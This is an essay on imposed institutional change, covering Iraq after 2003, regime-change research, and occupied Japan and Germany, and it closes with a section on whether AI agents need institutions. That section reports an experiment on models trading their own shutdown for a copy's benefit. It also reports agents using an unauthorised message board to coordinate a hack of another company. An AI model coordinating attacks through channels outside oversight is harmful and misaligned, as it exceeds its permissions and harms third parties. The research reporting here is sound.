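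The history of the police makes it harder to blame everything on Order 2. Garner had persuaded Bremer to spare the interior ministry, so the Authority kept the old police while it built an army from nothing. The new army became fairly competent after several years, but the police took even longer and were themselves a serious source of insecurity. *Learning From Iraq* (2013), by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, who audited the American spending, gives one likely reason. Tribal and community leaders often vetted police recruits, which opened the force to patronage and militias, while the Americans supervised army recruitment.

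### Who wanted the purge?

Bremer's defence of Order 1 is stronger, because Shia and Kurdish leaders did demand it and complained that he was too lenient. In a poll released in August 2003, 27% of Iraqis wanted all Baathists removed from office and another 67% wanted some removed. This shows wide support for a purge but not for one of any particular size, so Garner, who wanted to remove only a couple of senior officials from each ministry, could have cited the poll too.

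Dobbins and colleagues also point out that the order was mild by historical standards. It targeted about 0.1% of the population, whereas denazification affected 2.5% in the American zone of Germany. They think an elected Iraqi government would probably have dismissed more people to make room for its own supporters.

The Coalition Provisional Authority's de-Ba'athification rules allowed exemptions, for example for an official who had joined the Ba'ath Party to keep his job. The Iraq Inquiry records that a British general in the south hoped to "work quietly" for more flexibility. But Bremer handed the process to Iraqi politicians, and he told his staff in a December memorandum, *De-Ba'athification* (2003), that it was now an Iraqi matter. The politicians' commission, under Ahmad Chalabi and his deputy Nouri al-Maliki, had already cancelled the exemptions for Ba'ath Party members in the fourth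 rank. Every dismissal created a vacancy that a political party could fill. Bremer later called the handover a mistake.

The damage to the ministries is harder to measure. Rafi al-Eissawi, then finance minister, told the inspector general in 2012 that the purge had removed many competent officials with little real connection to the party and had left the government to "amateur people". Al-Eissawi was a Sunni politician, and the purge had angered many Sunnis. Other Iraqi leaders made similar complaints, but nobody compared ministries that lost many managers with ministries that lost few. Looters had also burned files that the remaining staff needed.

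### A law that made Iraq look for sale

The Coalition Provisional Authority issued 100 orders in 14 months. Its own list for September 2003 includes changes to the penal code, property leases, public salaries and the council of judges. Order 39, issued the same month, covered foreign investment. Until then, companies from outside the Arab world could not own shares in Iraqi companies. Iraqi experts wanted to let foreigners own between 10% and 30% of a company, but the final order allowed 100%, except in oil and other natural resources.

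A World Bank delegation told members of the Governing Council, the Iraqi politicians Bremer had appointed, that allowing 100% foreign ownership was the best solution. The Council agreed. According to one of its most influential advisers, it did so on condition that small and medium-sized Iraqi firms would get about $1 billion in credit. The American aid package that autumn contained $46 million for such loans. When the finance minister announced the reform abroad, newspapers reported that Iraq was for sale, and Iraqi businessmen were furious.

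Growing violence kept most investors away regardless of the law. Iraqi judges were also reluctant to apply the Authority's more controversial decrees. GJPI, a legal research project on Iraq, quotes former minister Ali Allawi as writing that the judges left a number of them "to gather dust". Where an order conflicted with older Iraqi law, many judges and lawyers preferred the older law. The interim constitution of 2004 nevertheless kept every order in force until Iraqi legislators changed that order.

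In 2006 Iraq's parliament replaced Order 39 with an investment law that still offered foreigners tax breaks and let them take their profits home. Part of the imported policy survived, but only after Iraqi politicians had rewritten it. That fits the cross-country finding that borrowed law does better where the borrowers adapt it. The policy's survival is little evidence of whether the law attracted much investment, since war and corruption were still good reasons not to invest.

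### What the money bought

The United States spent about $60 billion on reconstruction, including more than $25 billion on the army and police. The inspector general estimates that at least $8 billion of the total was wasted. The Americans spent nearly $40 million on a prison at Khan Bani Sa'ad, through four successive contracts, and work stopped before a single building was complete. The Iraqi justice ministry did not want the site. A plan to build 150 health clinics for $243 million became a plan to build 133 for $345 million. Inspectors found major defects in about 40% of the projects they visited, though they had chosen some of those projects because they suspected problems.

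Other projects worked well. The best workmanship the inspectors saw in Iraq was at a $3.7 million home for orphans and elderly people in Erbil, in the Kurdish north, where the contractor had asked local officials what they needed. A $185 million water plant near Erbil also succeeded, while a $277 million one at Nasiriyah, in the south, fell far short of its goals. A Kurdish official attributed the difference to local involvement. The north was also much safer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of local involvement from that of safety.

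Dobbins and colleagues judge the Authority's economic record more favorably. It introduced a new currency and controlled inflation, and the economy grew by 46.5% in 2004, although much of that was recovery from a collapse. Its engineers briefly raised electricity output above the pre-war level in October 2003, but blackouts continued as demand grew. The Authority charged nothing for power and had cut import tariffs, so Iraqis bought refrigerators and air conditioners and left them running.

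The inspector general's earlier history, *Hard Lessons* (2009), set out 13 lessons from these events. General David Petraeus concluded that US Central Command would apply nine of them in Afghanistan.

### Sharing out the ministries

Bremer had chosen the 25 members of the Governing Council partly by sect and ethnicity: 13 Shia, five Sunni Arabs, five Kurds, a Turkmen and an Assyrian Christian. Elected politicians continued to divide power this way, a practice Iraqis call *muhasasa*, or apportionment. By custom, the prime minister is a Shia, the speaker of parliament a Sunni and the president a Kurd. This arrangement is central to Iraqi politics, but the 2005 constitution does not require it.

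Voters approved that constitution in October 2005 by almost four to one, but more than two-thirds of voters in each of two mainly Sunni provinces rejected it. The same result in a third province would have defeated it. Many Sunnis therefore began under a constitution they had opposed. By early 2007 Iraq was close to civil war, and security incidents peaked that year at 185 a day.

The parties also divided up the ministries. Al-Eissawi told the inspector general that the parties had committees inside ministries whose sole job was to steer contracts to their own companies. An official who owes his post to a party has a reason to serve it, and a prime minister who dismisses him may lose the votes that keep the government in office. This corruption is very hard to stop because the people who would have to stop it also depend on it. But the system also gives each large party a reason not to overthrow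 the state, because each has a share of it.

### The army that disappeared at Mosul

In March 2013 the inspector general wrote that the success of the fund for training and equipping Iraq's army and police "stands out". By the end of 2011 Iraq officially had 933,103 soldiers and police. In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, attacked Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, with perhaps 2,000 fighters and took it in less than a week. The government officially had about 25,000 soldiers and police there, but local officials and officers said afterwards that the real number was 10,000 at most.

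In November 2014 the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers" in just four divisions. Some did not exist, as in Afghanistan. Others were real men who stayed at home and gave their commander part of their salary, which benefited both as long as nobody attacked. Iraqis called them *fadhaiyin*, or spacemen.

There had been earlier signs. For years more than 3% of the army's soldiers had gone absent without leave each month. A unit losing 3% a month without replacements would shrink by about 31% in a year (1 − 0.97¹²). The Americans had also struggled to get Iraqis to take over maintenance and supply.

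Order 2 had some connection to the army's collapse at Mosul, since several senior commanders of the Islamic State had been officers in Saddam's army. But the collapse came 11 years after the order, and many of the old army's officers and sergeants were back in uniform by the end of 2008. Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, had since promoted loyal commanders over capable ones and alienated many of the Sunnis who lived in Mosul. American advisers had left in 2011. The army that collapsed was largely the one the Americans had built and Maliki had reshaped, so its collapse is better evidence of how hard it is to build an army than of the harm done by dissolving one.

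### Elections, and then bargaining

Unlike the Afghan republic, Iraq's political order survived its worst defeat. The government retook Mosul in 2017 with the help of American air power and militias. Many of these militias are close to Iran, and they now draw state salaries but do not always obey the prime minister. The government could pay its soldiers without foreign donors because Iraq had been pumping more than three million barrels of oil a day since before Mosul fell. Shia and Kurdish parties also stood to lose far more from the collapse of the new order than from its faults.

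Iraqis have now elected six parliaments under the 2005 constitution, but parties decide who governs by bargaining after the vote, and the election results determine how strong each party is when that bargaining starts. In the most recent election, on 11 November 2025, turnout was about 56% of registered voters, and the coalition of the prime minister, Mohammed Shia al-Sudani, won the most seats, but he lost his job. The Coordination Framework, an alliance of Shia parties that formed the largest bloc in parliament, put forward Ali al-Zaidi instead (Wang and Li, 2026). Similarly, in 2010, Ayad Allawi's list came first but Maliki stayed in power.

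The bargaining takes a long time. Al-Zaidi took office on 14 May 2026 with 14 ministers (Xinhua, *Iraqi parliament approves 3 deputy PMs, 11 ministers after 5-month standoff*, 2026). The defence and interior ministries had no minister until 15 October, 11 months after the election. Even then, the parties could not agree on a migration minister (Reuters, *Iraq parliament approves remaining cabinet posts, PM deputies*, 2026). The new interior minister is Maliki's son-in-law, and one of the three new deputy prime ministers is under American sanctions (Aldroubi, *Iraqi parliament approves key cabinet posts, including US-sanctioned deputy PM*, 2026).

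A ministry without a minister still has civil servants, and a slow coalition doesn't prove that a state is failing. Other measures suggest that the Iraqi state is weak but has improved somewhat. Transparency International rates countries by how corrupt experts and business people think their officials are, on a scale from 0 (most corrupt) to 100 (least corrupt). It gave Iraq 18 for 2018 and 26 for 2024.

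### What dismissed staff take with them

When an institution dismisses its staff, it loses their knowledge of how the work gets done, their contacts and their reasons to cooperate. The army's later history shows how hard these are to replace. It filled many of its posts for officers and senior sergeants with people who had served under Saddam, but nearly a third of these posts were still vacant in 2008, five years after Order 2. The dismissed soldiers also kept their training and, in most cases, their weapons.

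This supports the fairly narrow rule that an occupier who needs an institution should keep its people on the payroll until it knows which of them it can do without. Iraq alone cannot prove that rule. The dismissals Bremer ordered came within weeks of an invasion, the looting of the ministries and the fall of a dictator, after more than a decade of sanctions. Any of these could have wrecked the state without the dismissals. The police kept their jobs and did no better than the institutions that were dismantled. In occupied Japan, the Americans governed through the existing officials and had far less trouble, but Japan's government had surrendered intact, and its people were not fighting one another over who should control it.

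## When has institutional change imposed from outside lasted?

West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Allies defeated and occupied them in 1945, and supporters of later interventions have often cited both countries. Critics cite Afghanistan and Iraq. A few famous cases cannot show what usually happens, so political scientists have also tried to count every time one state overthrew another's government.

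### The overall record

The political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten define *foreign-imposed regime change* as one government using force or coercion to remove the effective leader of another state, which remains formally sovereign. Their list has 107 cases since 1816, according to *Article Review 26* (Peceny 2014), an assessment of their work. An early case is Austria's removal of revolutionaries from the government of the Two Sicilies in 1821, and the last is the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003. *Forced to Be Free* (Monten and Downes 2013), their study of democracy, uses the 70 cases from the twentieth century.

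Downes and Monten's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* uses *matching*, which pairs each target of intervention with countries that had similar domestic conditions but no imposed regime change. Comparing each target only with its own past would be misleading, because many countries became more democratic during the century without being invaded. On average, the targets gained little democracy compared with similar states, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democracies that intervened did no better at promoting democracy than dictatorships did, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

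Interventions that replaced only the leader were the least likely to lead to democracy. The new ruler often has little support at home, depends on the foreign power and has good reason to fear a free election. Examples include the Shah of Iran, whom an American-backed coup restored to full power in 1953, and Augusto Pinochet in Chile.

Interveners who also built institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, had more success, but only where conditions already favoured democracy. Downes and Monten identify these conditions as a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous population and earlier experience of representative government. Democracy also returned to France, Belgium and the Netherlands when the Allies drove out the Germans, but those countries were getting their own institutions back after a few years, so their cases don't show that outsiders can create new ones.

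### Outsiders choose hard cases

Rich, stable democracies seldom give anyone a reason to invade them, and they are hard to defeat. Outsiders mostly overthrow the governments of weak or poor states, which are also the least likely to become democratic afterwards. A low success rate may therefore reflect the choice of countries more than anything the interveners did. Researchers try to correct for this by matching these countries with similar ones where no one intervened, but they can only account for differences they have measured.

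The correction considerably weakened the results on building institutions. Across all 6,618 observations, efforts to build institutions were associated with clear gains in democracy. In the matched data, the association was significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a result at least that strong up to one time in ten. Researchers usually want no more than one in twenty. Some of the apparent success of institution-building was therefore probably due to the characteristics of the countries where interveners tried it. But matching also leaves fewer cases to analyse, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

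Peceny agrees that the matched results deserve more weight, but he thinks the definition leaves out some successes. It excludes foreign intervention to settle civil wars, such as the Dayton agreement in Bosnia, even though several countries became consolidated democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions. It also excludes El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally towards elections without deposing its leader. But the list omits failed attempts too, such as American support for the rebels in Angola. Peceny suspects that adding both kinds of case would leave the average about the same, though nobody has checked.

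Regime change also carries a risk of civil war. More than 40% of the states that experienced it had a civil war within ten years, according to *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by Downes excerpted on the history website Bunk. That rate doesn't account for the fact that many of these countries would have been at risk anyway. Downes's later book, *Catastrophic Success*, concludes that regime change itself makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. A 2021 review of the book in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, reports that replacing one leader with another is both the most common type of regime change and the most likely to end in civil war.

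### Troops, money and time

In *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), James Dobbins and his colleagues at RAND were more hopeful about what effort could achieve. They compared American-led nation-building in Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. They accepted that wealth, homogeneity and democratic experience make the task easier, but they thought the most important factors an outside power can control are how many troops it sends, how much it spends and how long it stays. None of the efforts to impose democracy had taken hold in less than five years.

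The study's own figures only loosely support the conclusion that success depends on effort. At the end of the war the United States had about 100 soldiers for every 1,000 people in its zone of Germany, but only about five per 1,000 in Japan, roughly the same as in Somalia, where the mission failed. Foreign aid over the first two years came to a little over $200 per person in Germany and more than $800 in Kosovo. Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of effort from the effect of the country. A government may also stay longer where things are going well, in which case success would be partly a cause of the long stay.

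### What the Americans changed in Japan, and what they kept

Japan still had a working government when it surrendered in August 1945. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, had orders to work through the emperor and the existing ministries. His staff sent instructions to the Japanese cabinet, and Japanese officials carried them out. The occupiers abolished the army and navy and broke up the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police. They barred about 200,000 people from public life, but most were military officers, and the civil service remained largely intact.

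The constitution changed much more. MacArthur's staff drafted a new one in about a week in February 1946. It transferred sovereignty from the emperor to the people, granted women equal rights and renounced war. But the Japanese had already been electing a parliament since 1890, under the Meiji constitution, and all men over 25 had gained the vote in 1925. That parliament passed the new constitution as an amendment to the old one. Japanese negotiators won back an upper house that the Americans had left out, and legislators added a right to a minimum standard of living.

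Only some of the reforms made during the occupation of Japan survived after it ended in 1952. The land reform lasted. The government had bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants, which cut the share of farmland under tenancy from nearly half to about a tenth. The Americans had also given towns their own police forces and had voters elect local school boards, but Japanese governments put the police back under stronger central control in 1954 and replaced the elected boards with appointed ones in 1956. Reversing the land reform would have meant taking farms from millions of voters, whereas few people had as much to lose from a change in who ran the police.

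### West Germany's second attempt at democracy

Germany had no national government left in May 1945, so the Allies governed it directly, each in its own zone. In the western zones they revived local councils first, then state governments. In 1948 and 1949 delegates chosen by the state parliaments wrote a constitution, the Basic Law, within limits that the western Allies had set.

Germans had elected a national parliament since 1871 and had lived in a parliamentary democracy, the Weimar Republic, from 1919 to 1933. Many of the delegates who drafted the Basic Law had been politicians in that republic and wanted to correct its faults. Under Weimar, parties that agreed on nothing else could combine to bring down a government, so the Basic Law lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. It also added a constitutional court with the power to strike down laws.

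West Germany kept many of its older institutions, including the civil code of 1900, the career civil service and most of the court system. It also kept many of the people who worked in them. A 1951 law let most of the officials the Allies had dismissed return to public service, including many who had served the Nazis. This gave the new state experienced staff, but it also meant that some judges who had enforced Nazi law soon returned to the bench.

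### Four explanations for the successes

Downes and Monten attribute the results partly to the fact that Japan and West Germany already had industry and little ethnic or linguistic division. This explains why both countries soon had competent governments again, but not why those governments were democratic, since the same officials and factories had served dictatorships. The occupier's aims clearly mattered, because East Germany started with the same laws, language and history as West Germany, and the Soviet Union built a dictatorship there that lasted until 1989.

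East Germany also complicates the argument from total defeat. Defeat had discredited the old rulers and left nobody able to fight the occupiers the way insurgents later did in Iraq and Afghanistan. This let the occupiers build the kind of state they wanted, which was a democracy in the West and a communist dictatorship in the East.

The Soviet threat gave West Germans and Japanese a reason to accept American troops, and it gave the Americans a reason to stay and spend money. South Korea faced a similar threat and also began under American occupation, yet it had authoritarian governments for most of the period up to 1987. It was much poorer than Germany or Japan in 1945, which supports the view that economic development matters.

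The length of the occupation also cannot explain much by itself. The United States occupied Haiti for 19 years, from 1915 to 1934, and left no lasting democracy. It occupied Japan for less than seven years, although American troops remained there under a treaty. The two successes had all four advantages at once, so we cannot tell from them which were necessary.

### The French in Germany

Earlier French occupations offer a better comparison, because they affected some German territories and not others. After 1792 the armies of revolutionary France, and later Napoleon's, took over much of western and north-western Germany. France held the Rhineland for about two decades and ran other areas for a few years through satellite states such as the Kingdom of Westphalia.

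*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) used this history to test whether imposed reforms can help an economy. The French introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. They attacked landlords' privileges and abolished the guilds, which controlled entry to most trades. In Cologne and Aachen, guild restrictions had delayed the adoption of new spinning and weaving machines. The French occupied these areas to secure their borders and weaken aristocracies, not because the areas had good economic prospects. If that is right, later differences between occupied and unoccupied areas could be a result of the occupation.

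The study covers 19 territories, eight of which the French ruled for between three and 19 years. The main comparison is with five unoccupied territories west of the Elbe, because landlords further east had more power over peasants. Historians have no good income figures for the period, so Acemoglu and colleagues measured prosperity by urbanisation, the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

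| Year | Occupied territories | Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 8.0 |

The gap more than doubled between 1800 and 1900, and all of that growth came after 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues think the reforms mattered most once industrial technology arrived, because new firms could then enter trades that guilds would have closed to them. But the occupied areas were already ahead in 1800, before most of them came under French rule, and their proportional lead fell from 39% in that year to 22% in 1900.

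To estimate the effect, the researchers allowed each territory its own starting level and all of them a common trend. They then asked how much extra urbanisation went with each year of French rule. For 1900 the answer was 0.634 percentage points, so 19 years of French rule went with

19 × 0.634 ≈ 12 percentage points

more urbanisation. The standard error of 0.408 is large, and by the usual calculation the plausible range for 19 years runs from about −3 to +27 points. The estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 taken together come very close to the conventional standard for statistical significance.

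In a second calculation, the researchers examined the reforms themselves, scoring each territory by the average number of years four reforms had been in force: a civil code, the end of serfdom, the conversion of feudal landholdings and the abolition of guilds. Each extra year was associated with about 0.29 more points of urbanisation. By 1900 the occupied territories averaged 73 on this index, and the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe averaged 54. That difference would account for roughly five of the eight points in the table.

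After Napoleon fell in 1815, most of the Rhineland passed to Prussia, but people there who had done well under French rule fought successfully to keep the French civil and commercial codes. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms, because their claim to rule depended on the old order.

In a 2009 working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that their evidence did not support the view that institutions cannot be transplanted. In the published article, they made the narrower claim that imposed, radical reform does not always fail, and acknowledged that the positive effects are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

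### Were the dates right?

The economic historians Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley rejected even the narrower claim. In *The French revolution and German industrialization* (2015), they changed 31 of the 57 reform dates. Acemoglu and colleagues had recorded Westphalia's civil code as lapsing in 1815 and returning only in 1900, when all of Germany adopted a single code. Kopsidis and Bromley replied that Prussia, which took over the area, never restored the old legal order. They also stopped counting the abolition of serfdom as a separate reform, because serfdom had almost disappeared from western Germany before the French came. Their changes greatly alter the average scores for 1850.

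| | Original index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied territories | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

On the corrected dates, most of Germany reformed at about the same time, whether or not the French had been there. This result depends on Kopsidis and Bromley's decision to treat a new constitution or an edict as equivalent to a civil code if it also established equality before the law. That is reasonable if the question is what rules people lived under, but both sides have difficulty dating a gradual change to a single year.

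French rule was also often short and less radical than it appeared. According to the population figures in both studies, only about 36% of the people in the occupied territories lived where the French stayed for 19 years, and elsewhere the French stayed for three to six. Napoleon often wanted soldiers from his German allies more than reform, and nobles used the language of the code to redefine their feudal rights as private property. When the Grand Duchy of Berg, one of his satellites, tried to abolish landlords' commercial privileges in 1811, local authorities and landlords ignored the decree.

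Kopsidis and Bromley think coal explains the later growth of towns better. Railways and steelmaking created a huge demand for coal from the 1840s, and the French had occupied two of the three largest coal-producing territories. Acemoglu and colleagues had tested for this by leaving out the Ruhr coalfield, which barely changed their results, but they kept in the Rhineland, which also had coal. Kopsidis and Bromley's model is weak too, because it explains urbanisation partly by the share of people working in agriculture, which falls more or less automatically as people move to towns.

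### Was the west already richer?

In *Can Institutional Transplants Work* (2021), the economist Jeremy Edwards raised a more basic statistical objection. The usual formulas for uncertainty assume many independent territories, but the study he criticised had only 13 or 19. Using a method designed for small samples, he found that the effect of a year of French rule on urbanisation in 1900 could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.73 and +2.18 points. Over 19 years, the range is −33 to +41 points, which includes both great harm and great benefit. With the corrected reform dates, the remaining signs of a positive effect also disappeared.

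Edwards also doubts that urbanization is a good measure of prosperity, because much early German industry was in the countryside. Around 1800, about a quarter of the population was urban in both western and eastern Prussia, but manufacturing employed 9.7% of the population in the west and 3.6% in the east. The French mostly ruled the west, so a simple comparison could attribute to French rule an advantage the west already had.

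This problem also affects a more detailed study of Prussia, *Institutional Transplant and Cultural Proximity* (Lecce and Ogliari, 2019), which found that French reforms worked better in counties that were culturally closer to France. Its main measure of closeness was the share of Protestants in 1871, with fewer Protestants counting as closer because France was mostly Catholic. The result would fit the finding that borrowed law does better where people already know its principles. But the occupied counties with fewer Protestants also tended to lie further west. In Edwards's version of the analysis, French rule in a county with no Protestants was associated with teachers' incomes about 13% higher. Once he took account of how far east each county was, the estimate changed to 4% lower incomes, and a similar estimate for labourers' wages went from 15% higher to 17% lower.

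Edwards concludes that Prussia offers no evidence that the French reforms helped, whatever the local culture. But his test is limited because the French controlled 67 of the 68 counties in the Rhineland and all 33 in Westphalia, which left him almost no unoccupied neighbours for comparison. Adding a control for longitude to the study by Acemoglu and colleagues also made their estimate larger. The data are too thin to show whether French rule made Germany richer.

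There is stronger evidence that the reforms survived than that they brought economic benefits. The Rhineland kept the French code for the rest of the nineteenth century, long after France could have enforced it. For most of that time the region belonged to Prussia, which had begun its own reforms after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. *Explaining German Economic Modernization* (Kopsidis and Bromley, 2021) describes the Prussian programme as more coherent than anything in the French-controlled territories. Prussian officials designed that programme themselves under foreign pressure, much as Japanese officials did with their own reforms in the Meiji period.

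### Conditions for lasting change

These researchers disagree about much, but their cases suggest two conditions that help imposed change last. The first is an existing base of skills and organisation. Downes and Monten find it in the wealth and political history of the countries that became democratic, and Edwards finds it in the Rhineland's early industry. The RAND researchers also accept that it helps. The second is the presence of local people who would lose if the reforms ended. The Rhineland's new elite and Japan's new landowners preserved the reforms after the foreigners left, while Hanover's returning rulers had strong reasons to undo them.

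Researchers disagree mainly over how far an outside power can make up for poor conditions. Dobbins and colleagues thought that more troops, money and time would improve the odds of success. Downes and Monten found that deliberate efforts to build democratic institutions achieved little without favourable conditions. The two views are compatible if effort helps mainly in countries already close to success, but then it would help least where outsiders most often intervene.

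Researchers also disagree about whether rapid change lasts. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the French succeeded because they changed many things at once and weakened the people who could have reversed them, as the Allies later did in Germany and Japan, though they say they cannot prove it. Kopsidis and Bromley think that lasting change in Germany was gradual and mostly home-grown. The occupation of Japan partly supports both views. The Americans rewrote the constitution and redistributed the land within a few years, but they relied on Japanese ministries to carry out the work.

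## Would AI systems have to build institutions of their own?

In Japan and western Germany, the occupiers could rely on people who had already run ministries, courts and elections together. A new group of AI systems would have no such shared experience. Companies now offer *AI agents*, which use a large language model to pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser. These agents increasingly deal with each other. Whether they need anything like courts and contracts depends on whether they face the problems that these solve for people: conflicting aims, hidden information and promises that one side may break.

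### The case for rules

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve. Its developers specify its goals imperfectly, much as the parties to a contract fail to foresee everything that could go wrong. The developers also can't read the trained network well enough to check which goals it has learned. Anyone who deals with the agent is therefore as unsure of its aims as a merchant is of a stranger's.

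The Maghribi traders could shut out a cheat because he had one name and one reputation. An AI agent's owner can start a copy under a new name in seconds, so a reputation means little until something ties the copies to a lasting identity. Hadfield and Koh think agents will need registration, someone who is liable for what they do, and records of past behaviour. These records are hard to design because a permanent blacklist could exclude an agent over a single accident, while records that agents can falsify may be useless. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down once they can manipulate their records.

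*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two personal assistants that try to book the same hotel room for different users. One user mainly wants to be near the beach, and the other wants good public transport. The assistant whose user cared less could give up the room in exchange for a payment, then spend the money on something its user cared about more. That requires a currency both assistants accept and some assurance that the payment will arrive.

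Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect an economy of this kind to emerge by accident, with close links to the human one. They want people to design its rules in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone can intervene. They cite as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

Designing rules in advance has a poor record among humans, but it may be easier to do for AI agents. Nelson pointed out that nobody can try out a court in a laboratory. Developers can, however, test a market for agents in a sealed simulation and run it again with one rule changed.

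### Are the models a social technology?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, and argues that it is a mistake to treat the models as agents at all. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a large model condenses a huge body of writing into something people can search and rework. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of workers who rated the model's answers during training. On this view, the models depend on human institutions and labour, and it makes little sense to ask what institutions they would build for themselves.

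This describes well where the models' abilities came from, but the prediction that went with it has held up less well. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that larger versions of existing designs would not become intelligent agents. Eighteen months later, agents built on such models had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They may be right about the motives, since people still supply most of the goals, but the two assistants competing for the same hotel room can come into conflict without motives of their own.

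### What copies could do without

Some human institutions exist because of human limits. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, so firms have to monitor them, and that people can pass on only part of what they know. Developers could in principle train AI agents not to shirk, and employers would then not need the threat of ending a contract to keep them working. Agents can also exchange information almost instantly.

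AI systems would not lack the numbers to build institutions either. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that a human takes decades to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained model onto every computer it has. In a sense, deploying the model immediately creates a small civilisation's worth of minds. The page estimates that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. It also acknowledges that such instances do not all work in harmony today, and it puts little weight on comparing an instance with a person.

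Copies might also be able to trust each other without a court. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how, using programs that can read each other's code. Without a fine, both players in Basu's game cheat and get 2 each instead of 7. Suppose each player instead submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise cheats. Two such programs cooperate, and each player earns 7. A player who switches to a program that always cheats gets only 2, because the programs no longer match and the other one cheats too. Neither player gains by switching, so they don't need an officer to impose a fine.

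Reading each other's code works for short programs that decide everything by a fixed rule. But an AI agent's behavior depends on its *weights* (the billions of numbers that training produces), its instructions and everything it has read so far, so two agents with identical weights can behave differently. Each agent would also need proof that the other was running the code it had shown. And since nobody can reliably tell an agent's aims from its weights, checking that the weights match would show only that the two agents began as the same model.

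### Do copies want the same things?

The two assistants in the hotel example could be copies of one model, and each would still try to get the room for its own user. So copies with different tasks can have opposed aims. It is less obvious whether they favour each other anyway.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested this on three recent models. Each model had to earn credits to pay for its computing, which cost 10 credits a round, and it would shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages of tasks that paid different amounts to itself and to another instance. In one example, a model with 9 credits can take a job paying 1 credit, which leaves it with zero after the charge, or it can earn nothing and shut down so that the other instance gets 100.

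The researchers called the other instance either the model's "continuation" or its "fork". The descriptions were otherwise identical, and both said that the other instance had a copy of the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued a credit for either one as highly as a credit for itself. But when its own shutdown would bring the other instance 10,000 extra credits, it usually agreed to be shut down for a continuation and almost never for a fork.

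Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly everyone, including unrelated models, though it was more willing to let an instance shut down if that instance spent its spare credits on video games. When the two models learned that they were in a test that would run many times, with a score based on the average credits a model earned, Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its own copies over other models, which is a sensible strategy in that situation. GPT Sol 5.6 mostly kept more for itself.

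Perrault and Wilder warn that the setting was obviously artificial and that small changes in framing can transform the results. If changing one word determines whether a model will shut down for its copy, the model has no settled loyalty to copies. That may change, because Perrault and Wilder expect developers to train more stable attitudes into future agents.

Perrault and Wilder also distinguish an agent that values the success of its group from one that helps its copies only because they happen to share its goal. Only the first would keep helping if their goals diverged. According to an investigation published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of another company in July 2026. Perrault and Wilder think it would be hard to tell from the public evidence which kind of cooperation this was.

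How much agents remember can also affect whether they cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests of 28 combinations of a model and a game, using increasingly long records of past play. Cooperation fell sharply as the record grew in 18 of them and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. Two copies of the same model might therefore treat a partner differently if their records differ in length.

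### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Agents can still cooperate on a very large scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running at once proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the work took 2.7 million messages.

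OpenAI mentions no contracts, payments or courts among these agents, and they had little use for any. The company's staff had given them all the same goal and did much of the organising, much as a firm's managers do. They gave separate groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, the staff moved agents over from other projects and showed them the solution. Later the staff used another AI system, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

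Mathematics also removes much of the need for trust. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If one agent tells another that a lemma is true, the second can ask for a proof. An agent renting a flat can't check in the same way that the landlord will fix the boiler.

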